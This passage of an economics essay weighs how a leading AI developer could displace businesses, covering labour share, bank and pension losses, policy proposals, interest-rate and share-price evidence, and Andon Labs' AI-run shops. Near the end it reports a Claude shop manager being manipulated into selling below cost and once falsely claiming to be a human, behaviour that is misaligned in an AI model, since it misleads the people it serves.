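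These objections suggest that the slow case is too slow, but they don't establish how fast growth would be. The essay acknowledges that suggesting extensions is vastly easier than building a model that includes them. Even if nursing and bricklaying improve as quickly as computing did, as Jones and Tonetti assume in their fast case, growth doesn't reach 10% to 13% until about 2040. A developer with a six-month lead would therefore be held back by weak links long before it could replace most of the economy. To avoid this, it would need robots that worked almost as soon as its AI did.

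### Who would buy the output

Even if output rises, most people may not be able to afford it. In Jones and Tonetti's long-run simulations, workers' share of national income ends up anywhere from zero to 100%. It falls to zero if machines can do every task, as in Restrepo's model. If people always have to do a few tasks, the machines' products eventually become so cheap that nearly all spending goes on human work.

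The labour share could fall sharply over the next few years. A paper by Korinek and colleagues, published by Anthropic's research institute, describes three scenarios for 2030 without saying how likely each is. In the mildest, American output is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI and unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points. In the middle one, output is 8.3% higher. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, output is 32% higher and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%.

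Suppose output without AI would be 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to the owners of capital. In the extreme scenario, output is 132, of which workers get 59.4 and owners 72.6. Workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI, and owners receive the whole gain.

Outcomes vary widely around this average. Wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been, and nearly one in five of those workers is unemployed. Wages in other jobs, such as construction, are 34% higher. These figures assume that robots don't improve quickly and that a displaced software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. Goldman's research suggests that changing occupations is harder than that, particularly for workers aged 35 and older (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

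An economy with very low wages would not necessarily collapse for lack of customers, because every dollar a company receives for its products becomes income for somebody. If less of it goes to workers, more goes to owners, who can spend it.

Suppose an economy can produce $100 billion of goods a year. At first, workers earn $60 billion and spend 95% of it, while owners receive $40 billion and spend half. Together they buy $77 billion of consumer goods. Companies buy the other $23 billion as new machines and buildings.

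AI then cuts workers' pay to $20 billion and raises owners' income to $80 billion. If their habits don't change, the two groups now buy only $59 billion of consumer goods. Somebody has to buy the remaining $41 billion:

- Owners could spend more on themselves.
- Companies could build more factories, robots and data centres.
- Governments could tax the owners and give the money to people who would spend it.

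If one of these happens on a large enough scale, the economy can still sell everything it makes. Investment can absorb much of the output for a long time, as in Binder's automated economy, where robots build more robots. The output also need not end up as things that ordinary workers buy, since owners might want laboratories, spacecraft or weapons.

But if companies raise investment only from $23 billion to $30 billion, the economy slumps. Lower sales reduce incomes, which reduces spending again, until output settles at about $73 billion. A quarter of the economy's capacity stands idle, even though AI has made it no less productive. This part of the lack-of-customers argument is right, and Korinek and colleagues leave it out of their model. In a slump, companies would also make the layoffs that Goldman thinks they are postponing.

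Central banks can fight a slump by cutting interest rates so that companies borrow and invest more, and governments can spend more or send people money. These measures can fail or come too late, as they did in the 1930s, but an economy with idle factories can expand quickly once people start buying again.

They would not reverse a lasting change in who receives the economy's income. Factories running at full capacity would still pay workers only $20 billion. Many existing businesses would also suffer even if total sales never fell. Workers used to spend $57 billion and now spend $19 billion, so a supermarket chain that sells mainly to them could lose two-thirds of its sales. It could become worthless because AI cut its customers' wages, even if no AI developer ever opened a supermarket. Companies that build factories and data centres, however, might have nearly twice as many orders.

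To give workers back the $40 billion they have lost, the government would have to take half of the owners' $80 billion. If AI also tripled output to $300 billion while wages stayed at $20 billion, the same $40 billion would be only a seventh of the owners' income. Jones similarly points out that there would be an enormous amount to redistribute in a world where AI changes everything. But owners with that much money would also have more power to prevent redistribution.

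Governments could run short of money just when more people needed help. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and owners' income at 15%. If $40 billion of income shifts from wages to owners, its revenue falls from $24 billion to $18 billion, even though output is the same. It would have to raise taxes on owners just to maintain its existing services.

### Debts, banks and pensions

A business can also fail because it made long-term commitments when prices were higher. Suppose a company sells a million units a year at $100 each. Each unit costs $80 to make, and the company pays $10 million a year in interest. AI cuts its costs to $50 a unit, but its competitors have the same AI and bring the price down to $55. The company now makes $5 million a year before interest and can't cover its interest payments. Unless it can sell about twice as many units at the new price, it goes bankrupt despite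 becoming much more efficient.

Stranded capital is equipment, buildings or software that loses its value before its owner has recovered the cost. If a company builds a $50 million call centre to last 20 years and AI makes it useless after five, the owners and lenders lose up to three-quarters of the money, or $37.5 million. They lose less if someone wants the building for something else. Customers aren't worse off, because AI answers their calls for less. Data centres can become stranded too. If new software did the same work with a tenth of the chips and demand grew only fivefold, half the chips would stand idle.

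Banks normally absorb a few losses on loans to failed companies, but a great many at once could make them insolvent. Suppose a bank has lent $100 billion, using $90 billion from depositors and other lenders and $10 billion from its shareholders. A fifth of its loans are to companies that AI ruins, and it recovers 40 cents of each dollar they owe. Its $12 billion loss exceeds its shareholders' investment, so the bank is insolvent. Its healthy customers may then find it hard to borrow, reducing output in industries that AI has barely touched.

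The bank's losses depend heavily on how fast the change happens. Suppose it makes five-year loans, lends the same amount every month and collects equal monthly repayments. If it sees the danger a year ahead and stops lending to the exposed companies, it collects about a third of what they owe before they fail, and loses $7.7 billion. With three years' warning, it loses $1.9 billion. But a bank can't always tell which companies are in danger, and if every bank stopped lending to an industry at the same time, companies that might have adapted would fail sooner.

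Many companies would need those loans, because reorganising around a new technology costs money before it brings any in. Productivity tends to fall after a company adopts the technology and rise later, a J-shaped pattern that World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* describes for manufacturers. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year. If it reorganises, it will earn only $2 million a year for three years, then $18 million a year afterwards. It gives up $24 million during the reorganisation and needs another three years to recover it. The company could fail before then if a competitor arrives in the second year or a bank refuses it a loan.

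Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that American factories did not finish switching to electric power until the 1940s, because they had to redesign their buildings, not just replace a steam engine. The delay gave owners time to wear out most of their old equipment and lenders time to collect most of their old loans. AI that helped companies plan their reorganisation would shorten this kind of delay, but training staff or rebuilding premises would still take much longer than rewriting software.

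Pensions depend on who owns the companies that gain. Suppose a pension fund has $40 million in bonds, $57 million in the shares of ordinary companies and $3 million in the shares of the leading AI developer. If the ordinary shares lose 30% of their value, the developer's shares must rise to almost seven times their value to offset the loss. If the developer has never sold shares to the public, the fund may own none of it and lose about $17 million. The fund's bonds could also lose value if the companies that issued them can't pay.

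Jones warns that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its risks sooner, because damaging one link can be enough to stop the whole chain. His example is a criminal who uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system. Governments can protect depositors and rescue banks, as they did in 2008, but they would have more trouble with an attack that destroyed records or stopped payments.

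### What governments and developers could do

The mildest proposals would slow job losses and help people change jobs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests tax breaks for companies that avoid layoffs and wage insurance, which pays people part of what they lose when they take a lower-paid job. If wage insurance covered half the difference, a programmer who went from $80,000 a year to $50,000 would receive $15,000 a year. Wage insurance works only if there is another job to take. Some of the tax breaks would reward companies for keeping people they would have kept anyway, and they would slow the reorganisation that companies need to survive. Amodei thinks these drawbacks are worth accepting because AI will probably make up for them by raising productivity.

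If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, Amodei expects many people to need long-term income support. He suggests paying for a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains, the profits people make when they sell assets such as shares. A tax on company profits collects little from a developer that spends everything it earns on new data centres, and a tax on capital gains usually collects nothing until the owner sells.

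A tax on computing power would be harder to avoid. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips, though he would use the money for safety research. Who ends up paying depends on how scarce the chips are. Suppose an AI system costs $1 an hour to provide but rents for $80 because there aren't enough chips. Customers already pay as much as they are willing to, so a tax of $20 an hour comes out of the owner's profit. If chips later become plentiful and the rent falls to $1, the same tax raises the price to $21, so customers pay the tax. A high tax in one country would encourage developers to build elsewhere.

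Public ownership is another way to share the gains. Governments could hold shares in AI developers or give every citizen an investment account, an idea Amodei also mentions. Suppose the US government owns a tenth of a developer that makes $3.4 trillion in profit a year and pays it all out. Each of 340 million Americans would receive $1,000 a year. A small stake therefore could not replace wages, even if the developer were more profitable than any company in history. The government would have to buy the shares before they became expensive, without knowing which developer would win. It would also profit from a company it was supposed to regulate. People in other countries would get nothing unless their governments had bought shares too.

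Developers could make a windfall commitment, a promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. If the same developer had promised half of its profits above 1% of world output (about $1.2 trillion), it would owe $1.1 trillion a year, or about $130 for every person on Earth. Such a promise is easy to make because most companies will never earn enough to owe anything, but later managers of a company that did might regret it. A developer could avoid paying by reinvesting its profits, or it could challenge the contract in court once it was richer than most governments.

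Antitrust law could deal with the concentration itself. A court could break up an AI monopoly more easily than a railway, because it could order the developer to give a full copy of its system to each of several new companies. Competition would make these companies pass most of the savings on to customers. But American law does not forbid a company to become a monopoly by making a better product, so a court would first have to find that the developer had broken the law. The US government's case over Google's search monopoly took almost four years to reach a ruling, far longer than the few months' lead a developer is likely to have. Copying the system would also give more companies a technology that might be dangerous.

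Amodei's latest proposal would slow AI development itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, and outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The law would also set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" by making developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

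He proposes the wait for safety reasons, but it would also limit how far one developer could pull ahead. If each generation of AI takes one month and is 50% better than the last, as assumed earlier, a half-year lead makes the leader's AI more than 11 times as good as its rival's. If the wait lengthened each generation to at least three months, the same lead would make it at most 2.25 times as good. Ten generations would take at least 30 months instead of ten, which would give the bank in the earlier example time to collect three-quarters of its loans to exposed companies instead of less than a third.

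The law would have to define "much stronger", and it would give developers a reason to release many slightly stronger models instead. It would also need the evaluators to inspect how companies use their AI internally. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and a wait would not by itself replace anyone's wages.

Anthropic has started to slow down voluntarily, delaying its next model by six weeks, until January, and moving more than 100 employees to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. A company that waits alone gives its competitors time to catch up or overtake it, so it has a commercial reason to want a law that applies to everyone. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports little enthusiasm for the proposals outside Anthropic. Amodei says that Congress can take several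 years to act. A law that took three years to pass would come too late if a developer took the lead next year.

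## What share prices and early cases show

Investors lose money when they misjudge which companies AI will ruin, so share prices are some evidence of how AI will affect firms. In 2026, software companies lost much of their market value because investors feared that AI agents would replace their products. A start-up let Claude run real shops, which is a more direct test of whether AI can manage a business.

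### What a share price measures

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits. Money that arrives later is worth less than money today, because today's money can earn interest in the meantime. At an interest rate of 5%, a dollar due in ten years is worth 61 cents now. At 10%, it is worth 39 cents. If a company's dividends (the profits it pays out to shareholders) grow at a steady rate forever, adding up the present values of all of them gives:

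P = D/(i − g)

P is the price, D is next year's dividend, and g is the rate at which dividends grow. The letter i stands for the yearly return that investors require, which is the interest rate on safe bonds plus something extra for risk. The formula works only if i is higher than g.

Suppose a supermarket chain's dividends grow by 2% a year. If investors require a 5% annual return, the chain is worth 33 times its next dividend. If they require 10%, it is worth only 12.5 times, even though it has as many customers as before. An AI boom that raised interest rates could therefore lower the value of many firms whose profits survive. Firms whose dividends grew faster because of the boom would do better. If the chain's dividends grew by 7% a year, it would still be worth 33 times its next dividend when investors required 10%.

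Very different expectations can produce the same fall in price:

| What investors expect | Price ÷ next dividend | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, with a required return of 5% | 33.3 | – |
| The required return rises to 7% | 20 | −40% |
| Dividends stop growing | 20 | −40% |
| A 53% chance that dividends end after ten years | 20 | −40% |
| Dividends are certain to end after ten years | 8.4 | −75% |

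A 40% fall could therefore mean that investors think a company is as likely as not to be ruined, or only that safe bonds have become more attractive.

By the same formula, ordinary shares would lose about 87% of their value if investors were certain that one developer would take every other company's profits after five years. Even if they saw only a 10% chance of this, the shares would lose almost 9%. But shares were still reaching record highs in August 2026, according to *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026). Investors as a group evidently didn't think this outcome was both likely and close.

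Investors could be wrong, as they were about many internet companies in 2000. They also can't react to something they don't know about, so if a developer hid its lead, as *The Last Company* recommends, share prices might give no warning.

### Halperin's case for watching interest rates

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, calls shares "a giant pain in the butt" as a guide to what investors expect from AI. Over the holiday weekend before September 8, 2026, for example, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. On September 8, Nvidia's shares fell by 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose by 15% (Roytburg 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). One analyst attributed this to traders selling Nvidia shares to buy other AI shares.

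Halperin gives several reasons why good news about AI might not raise share prices. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private at the time. Competition between them could keep the industry's profits low, and fear of dangerous AI could lead investors to sell all their shares. Faster growth would also raise interest rates, which would lower the present value of future profits.

He prefers to look at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Investors can observe them in the yields (annual returns) of inflation-protected government bonds, known in the United States as TIPS. The theory comes from a standard equation that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) apply to AI in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*:

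r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of the economy. The letter ρ (rho) measures how much people prefer having things now to later, and σ (sigma) measures how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. This σ is unrelated to the elasticity of substitution in Jones and Tonetti's model.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who expect to die soon also have less reason to save, because they won't be able to spend the money later. Expecting either outcome from AI should therefore raise real interest rates. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, Chow and colleagues calculate that raising growth from 2% to 10% would raise the real rate from 3% to 11%, and that growth of 30% would raise it to 31%.

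Rates in 2026 were far below that. Real Investment Advice's *Three percent real TIPS yields* (2026) reports that 30-year TIPS yielded 3.05% in mid-July. With the same values of ρ and σ, this implies growth of about 2% a year, which is normal for a rich country. Halperin also says the release of GPT-6 Astra added little to rates.

This is good evidence that most investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but it doesn't rule out that they see a small chance of it. Suppose they see a 5% chance of 30% growth and a 95% chance of 2% growth. Expected growth is then 3.4%, so the equation gives a real rate of 4.4%. The actual rate would be lower, because investors give less weight to a future in which they are already rich and an extra dollar matters less to them.

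Interest rates are an even weaker guide if most of the gains go to a few people, as the argument predicts, because people who expect to lose their jobs to AI have more reason to save. Chow and colleagues reply that the rich own most assets, so their choices matter most to interest rates, and that 30% growth would have to benefit the whole economy. Caleb Maresca of New York University disagrees. In his model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. If he is right, rates could be low even if a developer took most of the gains.

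### What moved interest rates

Real interest rates in 2026 were too low to suggest explosive growth, but they had risen by three or four percentage points since 2021. Halperin attributes some of the rise to AI companies' investment in data centres. Robertson reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026 by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. But the US government was on course to borrow about $1.9 trillion over the year.

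Borrowing on this scale can raise interest rates even if the data centres never pay for themselves. A rate rise caused by AI companies' borrowing therefore differs from one caused by households that expect to be rich. It makes investors require a higher return from the supermarket chain without giving its customers more money to spend.

AI news seems to have lowered interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025 in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* Yields on some long-term bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the standard theory with σ at 2, this would mean that each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year.

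Halperin thinks this suggests that the models disappointed investors on average. However, the falls came mainly around releases that led users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, to expect general AI sooner. It would be odd for forecasters to react this way if the releases were disappointing.

Another explanation is that wealthy shareholders might save their gains from AI and put some of the money into bonds. Faster growth could also make government debt safer by bringing in more tax. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* favours this last explanation. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which explanation is right, but they conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

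Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, used similar dates to study the longer-term rise in rates. They estimated the real interest rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. This rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Across the three-day periods around AI news, their four estimates of it fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points in total. News about government budgets explained only about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

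Two falls in AI shares in autumn 2026 gave conflicting evidence. Bond yields dropped sharply during the October sell-off. On October 15, the ten-year yield (not adjusted for inflation) fell to 5.10%, even though two inflation reports had been worse than expected (Yardeni 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). The drop looks as if investors had expected AI to raise growth and then changed their minds. But MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) describes panic buying of safe bonds, which can happen in any slump in share prices.

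AI shares fell again in early November, but this time the yield that investors required on ten-year loans starting ten years later did not fall. Brooks (2026) concludes in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* that government deficits, not AI, had pushed up long-term rates. One week of trading is too little to settle this, especially because investors were also worried about rate rises by the US Federal Reserve.

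### Software shares and software sales

Differences between share prices can show which companies investors expect AI to hurt, while interest rates can't. The S&P 500 index of software and services companies fell by more than 33% between late October 2025 and April 2026, according to 第一财经's Chinese business report *软件股的AI焦虑又来了，Astra成了新变量* (2026). An index of companies that rent out software over the internet fell even further, losing almost 40% between the start of 2026 and April 9, according to Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026).

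Many of these companies charge by the seat, meaning for each employee who uses the program. If AI lets 600 people do the work of 1,000, a customer needs 40% fewer seats. Agents could also operate the software, so employees would rarely open it.

Higher interest rates may explain part of the fall, because they lower the share prices of fast-growing companies most. In the share-price formula, raising the required return from 5% to 6% cuts the value of a company with 2% growth by a quarter, but it halves the value of one with 4% growth. Comparing software companies with slower-growing ones therefore doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

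Price changes on a single day are easier to link to AI. On September 8, the first trading day after the holiday weekend that followed GPT-6 Astra's release, shares in Salesforce and Intuit fell by about 4% and shares in ServiceNow by about 5%. Salesforce sells software for managing customer relationships, Intuit sells accounting and tax software, and ServiceNow sells software for organising office work. If investors' only fear was that AI would end ServiceNow's dividends after ten years, a 5% fall would mean that they had raised the probability of this by about seven percentage points.

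Less than two weeks earlier, investors had been buying software shares because of AI. Salesforce reported that quarterly revenue was up 11% on the year before, and its shares rose as much as 14% after hours. Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, reported a 37% rise in product revenue, and its shares rose more than 20%. Yicai (第一财经) notes that both companies were already earning money from AI products.

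Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, argues that the panic that wiped out about $2 trillion of software companies' value was unjustified for companies like Salesforce. An AI agent trying to close a sale needs the customer's contracts, complaints and past purchases, which Salesforce already stores. Henriques expects this data to complement AI, becoming more valuable as AI models get cheaper and more alike.

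But Salesforce has little bargaining power if its customers can easily take their records elsewhere. ServiceNow's Action Fabric product lets outside AI agents use the data and carry out tasks in ServiceNow's system, and the company bills customers by how often they use it. Such charges can replace revenue from lost seats only if customers find paying them cheaper than moving.

Sales figures can't yet show who is right, because customers often sign long contracts. Suppose a software company's contracts last three years and a third of them end each year. If AI leads 30% of customers to leave when their contracts end, revenue falls by only 10% in the first year. If the remaining customers pay 12% more for new AI features, revenue rises slightly. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, told analysts in December that the company has made its contracts longer. This protects its revenue but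 also delays any evidence that customers want to leave.

Salesforce's latest results supported both sides. Revenue in the quarter to October rose by 13% to $11.63 billion, but the company forecast growth of only 8% to 10% for the next quarter, and its shares fell by more than 10% after hours, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*. Some of the quarter's growth came from buying Informatica, which contributed $470 million, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without Informatica, revenue would have grown by 8% or 9%. Slower growth is a reason for a lower share price, but Salesforce still has customers and its revenue is still growing.

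Investors can also sell for reasons unrelated to a company's prospects. On November 17, Salesforce's shares fell by 9.45% without the company publishing any new figures. AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026) mentions fund managers who wanted to free up money to buy Anthropic's shares when it went public, as well as worries about technology outages. Analysts' price targets for Salesforce that month ranged from $165 to $475 a share.

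The falls in share prices are evidence that investors expect AI to reduce software companies' profits, but not that they expect one developer to take those profits. OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra, so Salesforce, its customers and its competitors could all use it. Salesforce has also connected its software to ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, even though AI developers increasingly compete with their customers.

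### Copying a program and replacing a company

An AI-written clone, a new program that does the same job as a commercial one, threatens a software company more directly than a chatbot does. But writing the clone is only part of replacing the company. A software professional told 第一财经 that the hardest parts of business software to copy are its connections to other systems, its controls over who may see what, its compliance with regulations and the years of data inside it. Customers have also built procedures around the software.

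Suppose a company pays $20,000 a year for a program and could get a clone for $5,000 a year. If moving the data, retraining staff and reconnecting other systems would cost $60,000, switching would take four years to pay for itself. If AI agents could do the same work for $10,000, it would take eight months. The cost of switching therefore matters more to the original program's seller than the cost of writing code, which AI has already reduced a great deal.

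A clone could ruin the original company without making anyone else rich, because clone makers would compete and pass most of the savings on to customers. An AI developer would earn large profits from clones only if it alone could make them, or if it owned something customers needed, such as the computing power to run them.

### Shops run by Claude

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, has tried to replace a manager instead of a program. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first trial, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Anthropic recalled in a later report that employees had talked Claude into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, far below cost, and that Claude had once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

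These customers were unusually good at finding an AI system's weaknesses and enjoyed it. Ordinary shoppers would probably cause less trouble, although a chain of AI-run shops would attract people who tricked them for a living.

The next trial was closer to a normal business. On April 10, 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and put a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge under the name Luna. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to make a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers.

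The AI then failed to schedule any staff for opening day, according to SFist's *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI* (2026), and kept ordering candles. An early account, *When an AI agent opens a new store*, put the shop's total revenue at $2,000, less than nine days' rent. The founders had not expected the shop to make much money.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had similar problems. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2026), the AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The staff put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

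By June, Andon Labs was using several agents in each business, according to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026). A lead agent acts as chief executive, and others handle purchasing, deliveries and messages to customers. This setup could prevent some mistakes if one agent checks another's orders, but it also creates the coordination problems that researchers have found in other AI teams.

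*The Last Company* attributes the poor results to the models' limited intelligence. That is plausible for the eggs and the missing staff, and stronger models have come out since. Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund, however, says Luna can buy stock, set reasonable prices and find workers, but may lack the strategic ability to turn these separate tasks into a profitable business.

A smarter manager would still have to pay Andon Market's rent. Suppose each of the shop's two workers costs $5,000 a month and the shop keeps half of every sale after paying for the goods. With rent of $7,500, its fixed costs are $17,500 a month, so it has to sell $35,000 a month to break even. Better management could help it choose products that people want, but it can't bring more people to the street or lower the rent.

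Even if Andon Market reached that figure, the shop next door could use the same AI manager. Andon Labs relied on Claude models, which were available to any paying customer and were not better than people at everything. A profit would therefore show that AI could run a small shop, perhaps for less than a human manager's salary. It would be much weaker evidence that a developer with a far better system of its own could put neighbouring shops out of business.
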